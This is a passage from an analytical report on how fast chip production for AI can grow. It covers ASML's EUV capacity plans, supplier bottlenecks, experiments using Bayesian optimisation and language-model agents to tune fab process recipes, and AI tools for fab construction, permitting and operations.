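ASML's *Press Release Financial Results Q2 2026* (2026) gives its 2026 capacity as around 65 standard machines, slightly below Patel's starting figure of 70. ASML calls these machines "Low NA" to distinguish them from a newer "High NA" type, whose optics gather light over a wider range of angles and can print finer patterns. In July, ASML planned to raise Low NA capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and was studying a further 30 per cent increase for 2028.

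| Year | Patel's forecast | ASML's plan, from 65 | Same increases, from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 91 |
| 2028 | between 80 and 100 | 110 | 118 |
| 2030 | a little over 100 | no figure | no figure |

Analysts and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, both used figures of 85 and 110 machines on the company's July results call, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The plan had grown since April, when ASML aimed for at least 60 machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

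In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the two 30 per cent increases planned in July would not meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028, according to Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). ASML gave no new target. Some customers were by then interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026).

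If ASML keeps to the July plan, it will pass Patel's figure for 2030 about two years early. Much of the ceiling he described therefore depended on how much production ASML and its suppliers had decided to prepare for. But ASML has yet to carry out the plan, and as of July it had not firmly committed to the second increase.

The total stock of machines would grow more slowly than annual shipments. Shipments of 65, 85 and 110 would raise the stock from between 250 and 300 machines to between 510 and 560 at the end of 2028, or by roughly 25 per cent a year. If shipments then stayed at 110 a year, the stock would be between 730 and 780 at the end of 2030, not much above Patel's figure of 700.

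If AI instead helped ASML and all its suppliers double output in 2029 and 2030, to 220 machines a year, the stock at the end of 2030 would be 950 to 1,000, about 29 per cent more than without the doubling. Even a dramatic speed-up in making machines takes several years to increase chip output dramatically, because each year's machines add to the large number that chipmakers already own.

Tom's Hardware reports that ASML booked sales of 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026. The yearly supply is almost four times that number.

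### More output from each machine

EUV capacity grows faster than the number of machines because ASML keeps improving their speed. In 2025 it expected its leading customers to add about 30 per cent more EUV capacity than in 2024 while buying roughly the same number of machines, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Dassen said in July 2026 that the 30 per cent rise in machines planned for 2027 would provide about 45 per cent more new wafer capacity, because ASML would no longer ship its slowest current model.

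A faster version, the NXE:3800F, should expose 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. ASML will ship only small numbers in 2027, so most of the benefit will come from 2028 onward. The company has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

Chipmakers can also upgrade machines they already have. Upgrades need no new building or extra cleanroom space, and Dassen said they add capacity "pretty fast". ASML's sales from servicing and upgrading installed machines reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about €400 million more than it had forecast, and Dassen attributed most of the difference to upgrades. If ASML could make 300 installed machines 10 per cent faster, chipmakers would gain as much capacity as they would from 30 new machines, nearly half of ASML's planned output for 2026.

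This is probably where cognitive automation could help soonest. Engineers could use AI to find the cause of a breakdown faster, predict which part will fail next or reduce the time a machine spends aligning each wafer. If machines ran 95 per cent of the time instead of Patel's figure of 90, they would make 5.6 per cent more exposures, equivalent to adding about 39 machines to a stock of 700. Even a machine that never stopped would gain only 11 per cent. Further gains would require stronger light sources and faster stages, which someone has to make and fit.

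The fab's other tools also need spare capacity. A lithography machine that exposes 10 per cent more wafers does not increase the fab's output if the etching tools after it are already fully occupied.

### Why suppliers expand cautiously

#### Fear of a fall in demand

The chip industry has had many booms and busts, and a toolmaker that expands just before a bust is left with idle factories and staff. ASML has to commit people, space and parts long before it delivers a machine, while customers' forecasts can still change. Market Business News' *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) distinguishes interest in a future order from a sale.

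Patel believes that caution builds up along the supply chain. AI companies know how many chips they want, Nvidia prepares for slightly fewer, and each supplier further down prepares for slightly less than its customer asks for. If four companies in a row each plan for 10 per cent less, the last one prepares for only about two-thirds of the original demand.

ASML made a mistake of this kind in 2025, when it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers wanted in 2026. Immersion machines are an older kind that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Because of the low forecast, shipments were weak in the first half of 2026. ASML expected to make up the difference in the second half and ship about 130 over the whole year, roughly as many as in 2025. The error delayed customers by several months, even though the necessary factories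 and skills were already in place.

The direct remedy is for buyers to make firmer orders, by signing longer contracts, paying in advance or promising to cover part of the loss if they cancel. Making the chips for each $50 billion data centre takes $1.2 billion of EUV machines, so AI companies could afford to carry a good deal of this risk. On its July investor call, ASML (2026) said that chipmakers were already signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which gave them the confidence to share forecasts several years ahead. ASML was also close to fully booked for 2027. It has since agreed higher prices with its main customers, with the full effect from 2028, which also makes expansion more attractive.

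Better forecasting with AI might have helped ASML in 2025, but the main uncertainty is how much other companies will decide to spend. Automation could reduce the risk indirectly. A factory that can switch its robots to other products loses less in a bust, and suppliers that deliver sooner, or fab owners that build sooner, don't have to forecast as far ahead.

#### Scarce skills

Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics and says they are all highly specialised. Zeiss can't simply hire a thousand more, because new staff need training and the only people who can train them are busy making mirrors.

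Cognitive automation could relieve part of this shortage. An AI system with access to a company's records could analyse measurements, suggest corrections and guide a less experienced technician through a difficult adjustment. But its help would be limited to what the records contain, and some of what an experienced optician knows comes from handling parts and may not be written down.

Physical automation would help more if robots could do the assembly and finishing work. Low volume has been a reason not to automate. Each machine needs 18 mirrors and related parts, so an output of 110 machines a year requires just under 2,000, in several different shapes. A company rarely recovers the cost of designing a special robot for so few parts. A general-purpose robot that could learn each task quickly would make automation more economical, but it would have to meet the standards of what Patel calls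 an "artisanal" process. Firmer orders also help, because they let suppliers start training people earlier.

#### Parts that take a long time to make

Patel says ASML depends on over 10,000 suppliers, including suppliers of suppliers. Many make unusual parts in small numbers and can't raise output quickly. For instance, to make more mirrors, Zeiss may need more of the equipment that coats and measures them, and that equipment has its own waiting list.

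Ordering early takes some of these waits off the critical path, but the buyer has to be confident enough to pay before demand is firm. Cognitive automation could help planners spot which of thousands of parts will run short next, or help engineers redesign a part so that more suppliers can make it. Robots could build and run more production lines. Neither would shorten a coating or test that takes a fixed time for physical reasons, although extra lines would let suppliers do more of them at once.

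#### Factory space, assembly and installation

ASML has enough factory space for now. Fouquet told analysts in July that both planned increases, which together raise yearly output by 69 per cent, would fit into its existing cleanrooms if ASML used the space better. Getting more machines through the same factory is a planning problem, which makes it a natural task for cognitive automation. Fouquet credited the faster output of 2026 to ASML's supply chain, factories and installation teams. Once ASML fills its existing cleanrooms, it will have to build more and will face some of the same construction delays as its customers.

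Assembly and installation are mostly physical work by trained teams. AI could help find faults faster during testing, and robots could in principle do much of the lifting, fitting and connecting. Firm orders would let ASML train more installation teams in advance but would not make any single installation faster.

### Memory, other tools and materials

EUV machines are one of several limits, and memory may become a tighter limit sooner. Patel's figure is 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, about three times the number of 3-nanometre wafers. At 200 gigawatts a year, memory makers would have to supply 34 million DRAM wafers a year, or 2.8 million a month. That would take about 28 fabs each starting 100,000 wafers a month, VerWey's threshold for the largest Chinese plants.

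ASML expected its sales for memory production to grow by more than 75 per cent in 2026, against just over 25 per cent for advanced logic (processors and similar chips). Memory makers need more EUV capacity because they are making more wafers and because their newest processes use EUV for more layers of each wafer. The number of EUV passes per DRAM wafer, which Patel puts at about five, may therefore rise. The new memory fabs will open in stages over several years, so construction speed matters here as much as the supply of tools.

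Most lithography on a leading-edge chip uses older kinds of machine than EUV. These machines handle about 50 of the roughly 70 passes on a 3-nanometre wafer, or 2.75 million passes per gigawatt for these wafers alone. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30 per cent in 2027 and is studying another 30 per cent for 2028, so that immersion capacity keeps pace with EUV.

Fabs also need tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection, as well as masks, resist, gases and blank wafers. Most of these have more than one supplier, so buyers can turn to another when one falls behind. A fab can still run short of a single gas or type of valve. Each additional gigawatt also uses about 231,000 blank wafers, regardless of how fast the lithography machines run.

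## Experiments on AI in chip process development

Even with every tool installed and connected, a new fab can't yet make many working chips. Each tool follows a recipe, which is a list of settings such as gas flow, pressure, power and temperature. Engineers have to find recipes that work together across the whole sequence of steps. An etching recipe that works on a test wafer may fail in production because an earlier machine left the film slightly too thick. Other faults come from stray particles and from tools whose behavior drifts over time, and these faults show up only on real wafers. Engineers therefore run wafers, measure them, trace the failures to particular steps, change something and run more wafers. AI could speed up much of this work, but not all of the waiting involved.

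### How long a wafer takes

Fabs measure the progress of wafers in days per mask layer, the time for one lithography step and the deposition, etching and other steps that go with it. The average is 1 to 1.5 days, according to figures from Semiconductor Engineering quoted in *semiconductor fabs ii the operation*, a guide by someone who has worked in fabs. Patel counts about 70 lithography passes for a 3-nanometre wafer, which would take 70 to 105 days at that rate. This is fairly close to Li's figure of more than three months.

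Wafers spend most of that time waiting. A SemiWiki forum member, jms_embedded, collected published figures of 1 to 2 days per layer and assumed that the total time is three to five times the processing time. By that estimate, machines work on each layer for 5 to 16 hours, and the rest is queueing. If a wafer never had to queue, 70 layers would take 15 to 47 days.

A few wafers come close to this. Fabs move wafers in batches called lots and give some lots priority. INFICON's *New Metric* describes the highest class, "hand carry" lots, for which staff often keep tools idle in advance so that the lot never waits. Such a lot should take close to 15 to 47 days, a range that was calculated rather than measured. Fabs allow very few hand carry lots because keeping tools idle for them delays other wafers.

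A fab's owner can also shorten the queues for all wafers by starting fewer wafers, as EmbeddedRelated points out, but the fab then produces less. A new fab is not yet full, so its queues may be short anyway, unless a tool breaks down and the fab has no other of that kind.

### A simple model of the ramp

If engineers wait for the result of each round of changes before making the next, the length of the ramp is roughly

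ramp time ≈ N × (w + a)

where N is the number of learning cycles, w is the time the wafers spend in the fab and a is the time engineers take to analyse the results and decide what to change.

Suppose a ramp needs six cycles and engineers spend two weeks on each analysis. Both numbers are invented, but the wafer times below come from the earlier figures of 70 layers at 1.25 days each, or 10 hours each if the wafers never queue.

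| Change | Cycles | Wafer time (days) | Analysis (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 88 | 14 | 612 | 1 |
| Analysis takes one day | 6 | 88 | 1 | 534 | 1.15 |
| Half as many cycles | 3 | 88 | 14 | 306 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3 | 88 | 1 | 267 | 2.3 |
| Both, and test wafers never queue | 3 | 29 | 1 | 90 | 6.8 |

Faster analysis alone helps little. AI would have to choose better changes, so that fewer cycles are needed, or help the fab move test wafers through the queues faster. A cycle can't be shorter than the processing time, so even an AI that got everything right on the first attempt would need several weeks to confirm that it had.

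Running more trials in parallel also reduces N. If engineers need 60 trials and can run ten at once, six cycles are enough, provided no trial depends on the result of another in the same cycle. The model's waiting time is too long for many changes, because engineers can test them on one tool or a short sequence of steps and get results within days.

### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

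The best-known experiment on AI in process development concerns one of these shorter tests. Lam Research, an American company that makes etching and deposition tools, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop the same etching recipe. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports the results.

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole into a film of silicon dioxide using plasma. Players could set 11 parameters, including pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. After each attempt, they received six measurements, such as the depth of the hole and its width at the top, along with an image of its cross-section. They won when all six measurements were within the target range. About one in 35,000 random recipes met the target.

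The contest used simulated wafers. Kanarik had first wanted to use real ones, but her boss suggested a simulation to avoid their noise and variability, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development*. The simulation also let her team repeat the contest hundreds of times. The score was the cost of reaching the target, based on actual laboratory costs. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the tool.

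Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They tried four recipes per batch on average and nearly always changed one or two parameters at a time. All six improved quickly at first, then struggled to get the last few measurements into range together. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

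The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a common method for problems in which each trial is expensive. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried recipe, the model predicts how far the result will be from the target and how uncertain that prediction is. One of the three algorithms in the contest then chose the recipe x with the lowest value of

predicted distance from target(x) − k × uncertainty(x)

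A larger k makes the algorithm explore unfamiliar recipes, while a smaller one keeps it near recipes that have already done well.

On their own, the algorithms beat the expert in only 13 of 300 runs. They had no training in etching and started from 32 random recipes. Kanarik's team ran each algorithm 100 times and stopped a run once it had cost more than the expert's $105,000. The team let one run continue to the end, which cost $739,000.

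The team then had the expert start the tuning and an algorithm finish it. The algorithm received the expert's results so far and a narrower range for each parameter. When it took over very early, the total cost was still higher than the expert's alone in most runs. At the best of the five handover points, the strongest algorithm reached the target at a median cost of $52,000, just under half the expert's cost. Handing over later raised the total cost again, because the expert was running trials that the algorithm would have chosen better. Kanarik and colleagues concluded that people should do the rough tuning and then leave the fine tuning to algorithms.

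Halving the cost may not have halved the time. At the engineers' batch size of four recipes, $105,000 pays for 84 recipes in 21 rounds. The algorithms generated only one recipe per round. The hybrid's $52,000 would pay for about 10 rounds at the engineers' batch size or 26 at the algorithms', so the number of rounds may have hardly changed. An algorithm that generated several recipes at once would be more useful for shortening a ramp, even if it wasted a few wafers.

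The fine-tuning result may matter more for new fabs than it appears from the contest, because a fab that copies an existing process starts with recipes that nearly work and has to adjust them to new tools. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms might have the advantage from the start in this kind of retuning, but they did not test this in the contest.

### Trials on real equipment

Later experiments tested Bayesian optimisation on real machines. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an industrial machine that uses a laser to cut finished wafers into separate chips. Several of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes such machines. The algorithm tuned 11 parameters across three passes of the laser to find settings that cut quickly without cracking or weakening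 the chips. To save material, it used microscope measurements first and only later tests that break the chips.

On production wafers, the algorithm took about three weeks and used four wafers. An engineer normally takes two to four weeks and uses two or three. An expert's recipe processed 3.01 wafers an hour, and a recipe based on the algorithm's final model processed 3.25, or 8 per cent more. An engineer then refined the algorithm's recipe and reached 4.03 wafers an hour, 34 per cent more than the expert's. Chips made with all three recipes were about equally strong.

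The dicing experiment therefore saved expert labour rather than time, since a technician could run the trials. The algorithm went first and the engineer finished, which is the reverse of the order that worked best at Lam. With only one round of refinement, this is weak evidence about the best order. In both experiments, an expert and an algorithm together did better than either alone.

In a self-driving laboratory, software runs the equipment as well as choosing the trials. Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy*, built one at the Japanese telecoms company NTT to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. It grew the films by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a target and they settle on the wafer. The software tuned four settings and judged each film by its Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder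 in which lower is better. The 56th of 66 runs gave 182 millielectronvolts, against a previous best of 280 for sputtered films. Repeating the run with the same settings gave 184, and those settings also worked on a different base material without further tuning.

People still loaded the wafers, up to five at a time, and carried each finished film to the optical instrument. The team says a robot could do the carrying. The team did not have engineers attempt the same task, so the experiment can't show how much time the automation saved.

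Kanarik and colleagues had pointed out that engineers may not trust recipes they don't understand. The NTT team addressed this problem by fitting a second model to the 66 runs and drawing simple rules from it. Temperature mattered most, and engineers could tune the settings largely one at a time before adjusting temperature and oxygen together. Rules like these could help when a process moves to another tool.

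Simple relationships can take far fewer trials to determine. *Machine learning for in-situ composition mapping in a self-driving magnetron sputtering system* (2025) reports that the laboratory needed fewer than ten experiments to learn how the deposition rate depends on power and pressure.

### Language models that tune recipes

The algorithms in the Lam contest wasted trials because they had no built-in knowledge of etching. Language models are trained on text about chemistry and chipmaking, so they might supply some of the knowledge that the human experts contributed.

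*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a test at Argonne National Laboratory of AI agents using two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5. The agents worked on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Each reaction should stop by itself once the surface is full. The agent had to use a simulated reactor to find doses just long enough for each reaction to reach that point.

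In most conditions the agents needed 10 to 15 trials on average, about as many as human experts report using for similar tasks. An earlier machine-learning method needed nearly ten times as many, but it also had to tune how long to flush out each gas. The film growth the agents settled on was typically within 2 per cent of the correct value. Hints also helped, and in one case telling the agent about the gas or suggesting a first dose cut the average number of trials from 21 to about 14.

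The agents were less dependable than these averages suggest. Repeated runs on the same problem gave quite different doses, and in one set of ten runs, three ended with a recipe the agent had never tried. When Yanguas-Gil added an unwanted reaction that never stops, the o3 agent recognised it in only 3 to 6 runs out of 10, depending on the reaction's strength. The agents' reasoning was mostly sound, but those that had tried only short doses had no data that could reveal the reaction. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The problem was much easier than Lam's, with two settings to find instead of 11.

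Language models can also add new rules to a recipe, which ordinary Bayesian optimisation can't do. Light distorts the shapes that a lithography machine prints, so engineers alter the mask in advance to compensate. When they find a new kind of error, they often write a rule for the affected pattern, which no preset list of parameters would contain. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that does this work using process manuals, an analysis of the chip layout and feedback from commercial mask-correction software. Each trial runs in software rather than on a wafer, so this part of process development could speed up a lot, though engineers would still have to check the finished mask on wafers.

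### From one step to a whole process

All these experiments deal with a single step or a small group of settings, while a chip goes through hundreds or thousands of steps. A process with 1,000 steps has about 500,000 pairs of steps that could affect each other. Most pairs don't, but engineers can't always tell in advance which ones do. An algorithm that finds a good etching recipe in 20 trials may have to start again when engineers change the underlying film.

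The experiments also leave out volume production. Rare faults matter a great deal over so many steps, and finding them takes many chips. To be 95 per cent sure that a fault affects fewer than one chip in 10,000, a fab has to test about 30,000 chips without finding it. At 300 chips per wafer, that's 100 wafers. Better analysis can't reduce that number much unless an earlier measurement reveals the fault.

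The teams also didn't test how long finished chips last. Engineers normally run sample chips at high temperature and voltage to age them faster, and these tests can take weeks. AI could pick better samples or spot early signs of wear, but the chips would still need time to age.

### Could simulation replace test wafers?

If a simulator could accurately predict the results of a whole process, AI could run most learning cycles on a computer. In the ramp model, N would then be only the small number of cycles needed to check the predictions. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* describes a future in which engineers develop processes virtually and use physical runs sparingly, for calibration and validation.

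*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, one trained to imitate an etching machine and the other to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe. The second network was trained on the imitation, then adjusted itself using results from the machine, which was also simulated. It found a suitable recipe in five rounds, which Gu and colleagues compare with at least 20 for Lam's hybrid method and 84 for a senior engineer.

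The comparison is unfair to the older methods. Gu and colleagues took the figures of 20 and 84 from the Lam paper instead of rerunning the contest on their own simulated machine. Their count of five also leaves out the data used to train the imitation, while Lam's players had to pay for every result. Improving the second network's recipe also requires knowing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. A simulated machine can provide this directly, but on a real tool, engineers would have to estimate it, perhaps with an extra test for each of the 11 inputs, or rely on the imitation.

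Even a single step is hard to simulate accurately. Lam calibrated its simulator with existing data and adjusted it until it qualitatively reproduced real etching results. That was enough for a fair contest but not for choosing a production recipe. The simulator's results varied by about 2 nanometres, partly because the team used a coarse grid to save computing time. Faster computers could allow a finer grid, but the plasma also reacts with the chamber walls and the wafer in ways that engineers can't fully measure.

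Neural networks can learn some of these effects from data. *EPreNet*, which presents a new network for predicting the shape of etched features, cites an earlier one that predicted etching bias with an average error below 15 per cent. Etching bias is the difference in size between the mask pattern and the etched shape. For a bias of 10 nanometres, a 15 per cent error is 1.5 nanometres. This may be acceptable for one step, but errors can add up over hundreds of steps. A network trained on past wafers is also least reliable for new materials and new kinds of defect, where engineers most need predictions.

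Siemens sells simulation software, but Jim Shiely, who works on chip manufacturing software there, writes in *Manufacturing Intelligence* that no amount of simulation can replace measurements of actual wafers. He expects AI to speed up experiments so much that measuring wafers and interpreting the results become the main limits.

Electronics360's *Semiconductor Equipment* reports that Lam plans to spend $3 billion over five years to raise the capacity of its laboratories by more than 50 per cent, from over a million physical experiments a year. Lam has its own simulator and several years of experience with these algorithms, but evidently still expects to need many more wafers. This doesn't prove that simulation has failed, because demand for Lam's tools is also growing quickly.

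Simulation will probably replace many test runs of single steps well before it can replace full passes through a fab. A blind test would provide better evidence. A chipmaker could record a simulator's predictions of yield and the most common defects for a new process, then run the wafers and compare the results. The predictions would have to hold for processes and tools that were not in the simulator's training data.

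A fab that reached its planned yield after two or three full cycles, when similar fabs had needed six, would be even stronger evidence. TSMC could make this comparison among its Arizona fabs, but it would have to account for what its engineers had learned from the earlier ones.

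## AI already used in planning, permitting, building and running fabs

Chipmakers and builders already use AI to plan new fabs and run finished ones, and government laboratories are testing it on permit documents. Most published gains are modest, and most are reported by companies that sell the tools.

### What better planning can change

Better planning can save time on a fab project. Before anyone cuts metal, engineers can check a three-dimensional model for places where ducts and pipes would collide. Software can compare many crew assignments and task orders, and even ten tasks that can go in any order have about 3.6 million possible sequences. AI could also predict late deliveries. If a stage needs ten deliveries and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, there is only a 35 per cent chance that all ten will. When something goes wrong, AI could replan work across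 the whole site overnight.

In a hypothetical project, a builder has to fit out two cleanroom bays, A and B. In each bay, one team draws the pipework, then a second installs the pipes, and then a third hooks up the tools. Each team can work on only one bay at a time. The drawings take 3 weeks per bay. Installing the pipes takes 8 weeks in A and 4 in B, while hooking up the tools takes 4 weeks in A and 10 in B. The builder starts with bay A, where a misplaced duct adds two weeks to the pipe installation.

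| Change, added to those above it | Total (weeks) | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Drawings A, pipes A, pipes B, hook-up B |
| Engineers find the duct problem in a model | 25 | The same |
| Teams start with bay B | 21 | Drawings B, pipes B, hook-up B, hook-up A |
| Drawings are ready before the crews arrive | 18 | Pipes B, hook-up B, hook-up A |
| Builder hires a second hook-up crew | 16 | Pipes B, pipes A, hook-up A |
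| Builder hires a second pipe crew | 14 | Pipes B, hook-up B |

Starting with bay B helps because the hook-up crew can begin its longest job early. If the drawings are ready in advance, only physical work remains on the critical path. The hook-up crew has 14 weeks of work and can't start until the first pipes are in, which takes at least 4 weeks, so even a perfect plan would take at least 18 weeks with these crews. Finishing sooner would require more crews, and finishing in under 14 weeks would also require faster work in bay B.

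The savings also overlap. If the teams had started with bay B, the misplaced duct would have caused no delay, because the hook-up crew would have been working there while the pipe crew fixed it. Adding up the weeks saved by each improvement can therefore overstate the total.

*A2DEPT* (2026), a paper on using language models to design algorithms, gives a general form of this scheduling problem. The planner looks for the schedule that finishes earliest, given that every task must wait for the tasks it depends on, no period can need more crews than are available, and total spending must stay within budget. Each task can have a fast, expensive version and a slow, cheap one. Even simpler versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Better AI could find better schedules, but the time saved depends on how good the human planner's schedule already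 was.

### Scheduling software on real projects

According to McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI*, a large fab project in North America used software that generates and compares construction schedules. The team found more than 90 possible improvements, shortened its timeline by two months, or 10 per cent, and cut costs by 12 per cent. Taking two months off construction would reduce Exyte's 38-month total for an American fab to 36 months, a speed-up of 1.06.

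McKinsey does not name the project or make clear whether the two months were cut from the planned schedule or the actual construction time. It also offers such software to clients with its partner ALICE Technologies. A summary in the same article lists two months and 12 per cent as "typical" results, although the text gives them only for this one project.

ALICE Technologies' *SEMIFAB CONSTRUCTION SOFTWARE FOR OWNERS AND CONTRACTORS* describes software that starts from one project schedule and generates thousands of alternatives, each with its own time, cost and use of resources. McKinsey and ALICE had introduced it to more than 35 clients and claimed schedules up to 20 per cent faster, according to Thibault's *McKinsey, ALICE Technologies partner on generative AI scheduling*. The 20 per cent figure is the best result, so it is a poor guide to the average. A tighter schedule also has less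 slack, so a late delivery that would once have been harmless may delay the whole project.

An independent test, *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025), found a serious weakness in language models as planners. Jain and Wetter gave several models scheduling problems of increasing difficulty, including one about moving a data centre. The strongest models nearly always produced a workable schedule when the only constraint was that some tasks had to come before others. Their success rate collapsed when the problem combined downtime, fixed time windows and tasks that could not run at the same time. A fab project has all three. For example, a crane may be out of service, a road may be open to heavy loads only at night, and two crews may need the same space above a ceiling.

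Newer models may do better than those of 2025. A language model can also pass the problem to a conventional scheduling program, which checks every constraint it receives. Someone still has to describe the constraints correctly, and if one is missing, the schedule can fail on site. Jain and Wetter used artificial problems, which can't show how well an AI-made plan works over two years of construction. An audit of finished projects that compared planned and actual dates at sites with and without the software would provide better evidence.

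### Digital models and virtual commissioning

Several chipmakers are building digital twins of their fabs, computer models in which engineers can test changes before making them in the real plant. McKenna reports in *NVIDIA Omniverse Digital Twins Help Taiwan Manufacturers Drive Golden Age*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that TSMC works with a start-up to turn flat drawings of new fabs into three-dimensional layouts. Planners use these layouts to find places where equipment would collide. The software can also lay out pipes over several floors in seconds, which takes engineers much longer. A saving of this kind shortened the invented project from 21 weeks to 18. McKenna does not report how much sooner any fab opened.

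Some of this work is still at the trial stage. Nvidia (2026) says TSMC is "exploring" a model called FabTwin for comparing tool layouts. SK Telecom completed a trial of digital twins at SK hynix's fabs in 2025 and plans to introduce them in stages, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*. SK hynix wants an "Autonomous Fab" by 2030, and Nvidia (2025) lists a faster ramp among the aims of its digital twins. Samsung showed a model of its Pyeongtaek fab at Nvidia's 2026 developer conference.

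Building the models takes a lot of work too, because the data comes from many suppliers in different formats. SK Telecom plans to have AI agents convert it, according to R&D World's *SK Telecom deploying NVIDIA Omniverse libraries in semiconductor fab digital twins*. MetAI (2026), a software company working with Micron, generates models of cleanrooms from engineering drawings. The company claims this makes planning more efficient but reports no measurements. Arcadis, a design and engineering consultancy, warns that digital twins are still fairly new in fab construction and that project managers sometimes neglect the data. A model can also miss a clash if crews depart from the drawings. Laser scans could reveal such differences, and Exyte makes them of its sites, according to its *Digital innovations*.

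In Exyte's virtual commissioning, engineers simulate a fab's energy and water use during design and compare different schedules. Exyte expects its use at a German fab to save millions of dollars and tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon emissions a year, and to pay for itself in less than six months. These savings come after the fab opens, so they are not evidence of faster construction.

Virtual commissioning could save time by revealing design errors, such as a pump that is too small for the pipes it serves, before crews build the system. Crews will still have to test the finished systems, because a simulation can't detect a leaking weld.

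### Environmental reviews and permits

The evidence on permits is better because it includes a peer-reviewed test. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test whether AI coding agents could draft parts of environmental impact statements. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a benchmark of 102 cases from published statements across 19 agencies. Nineteen experts, including biologists, engineers and lawyers, created the tasks. In each, the agent must write a subsection using detailed instructions and several reference documents. Anurag Acharya, who led the research, called the results promising but said the systems still need human oversight.

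The experts estimated that the agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15 per cent of drafting time, according to the US Department of Energy. Drafting is only part of getting a permit. If it took 4 of the 14 months that Exyte gives for American permits and design, a 15 per cent saving would save 18 days and cut the total from 38 months to 37.4, a speed-up of 1.02 times. More capable agents could save more drafting time, but many American fabs no longer need this kind of review.

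An agency also has to sort and answer the public's comments on a project. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes this as tedious work for experts and notes that the number of comments is growing, partly because the public also uses generative AI. If the agency's AI misinterprets or misses an objection, the agency may lose public trust or face a lawsuit, which could easily take more time than the AI saved.

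An agency can speed up permits by making a project a priority, with or without AI. The South Korean city of Yongin set up a task force for SK hynix's new fab and approved construction early, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on Phase 1 Fab at Yongin Cluster*. SK hynix had planned to start building the following month but started within days.

### Robots on building sites

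Blaschitz expects robotic equipment to ease the shortage of construction workers, but Exyte gives no example of robots shortening a fab project.

Robots are further along in factories than on building sites. McKenna describes the electronics manufacturer Foxconn training robot arms and humanoid robots to tighten screws, insert cables and assemble parts. Hooking up a tool in a fab involves similar movements, but a factory robot usually works at a station designed for it. A robot on a building site would have to move between rooms, work around other crews and cope with parts that don't quite match the drawings. The workshops that prefabricate pipe racks for fabs are probably an easier place to start. Robots there could save time on site by taking over work that crews now do in the building, provided the finished racks fit.

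### AI inside working fabs

In a working fab, AI can help with dispatching, which means choosing which batch of wafers each free tool should process next. Wafers spend most of their time waiting, so better choices could shorten the ramp to full production as well as raise output. Nvidia reports that TSMC improved its productivity "notably" by running these calculations on Nvidia processors, but gives no number. An SK hynix vice-president said that human experience and fixed rules alone could no longer handle the growing complexity of its fabs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. Even perfect dispatching would leave a queue in front of any tool that receives more wafers than it can process.

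After a tool breaks down, staff have to check it before returning it to production. McKinsey claims that automating these checks cuts downtime by 30 per cent on average, or about 15 hours per failure, which implies that a failure now causes about 50 hours of downtime. If a tool runs 90 per cent of the time and breakdowns account for the rest, this cut would raise running time to 93 per cent and output by 3.3 per cent. McKinsey itself estimates a 3 to 5 per cent increase in tool throughput from AI on the factory floor.

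McKinsey says that review boards in fabs take 9 to 12 months to assess a process change, including experiments and data analysis. AI that draws on earlier changes could help engineers choose which settings to monitor and how many wafers to test. McKinsey claims that this can shorten approval by up to 20 per cent, or around two months. This would speed up a fab's production ramp only if the ramp had to wait for that approval.

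Chipmakers also use AI to sort defects in images of wafers. According to Nvidia, TSMC's newer system finds nanometre-scale defects more reliably and needs less retraining when the types of defect change. Micron uses machine learning to spot new defect patterns. *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026) quotes Shisheer Kotha, Micron's director of smart manufacturing and AI in India, describing a "huge difference" from the older system, but he gave no figures.

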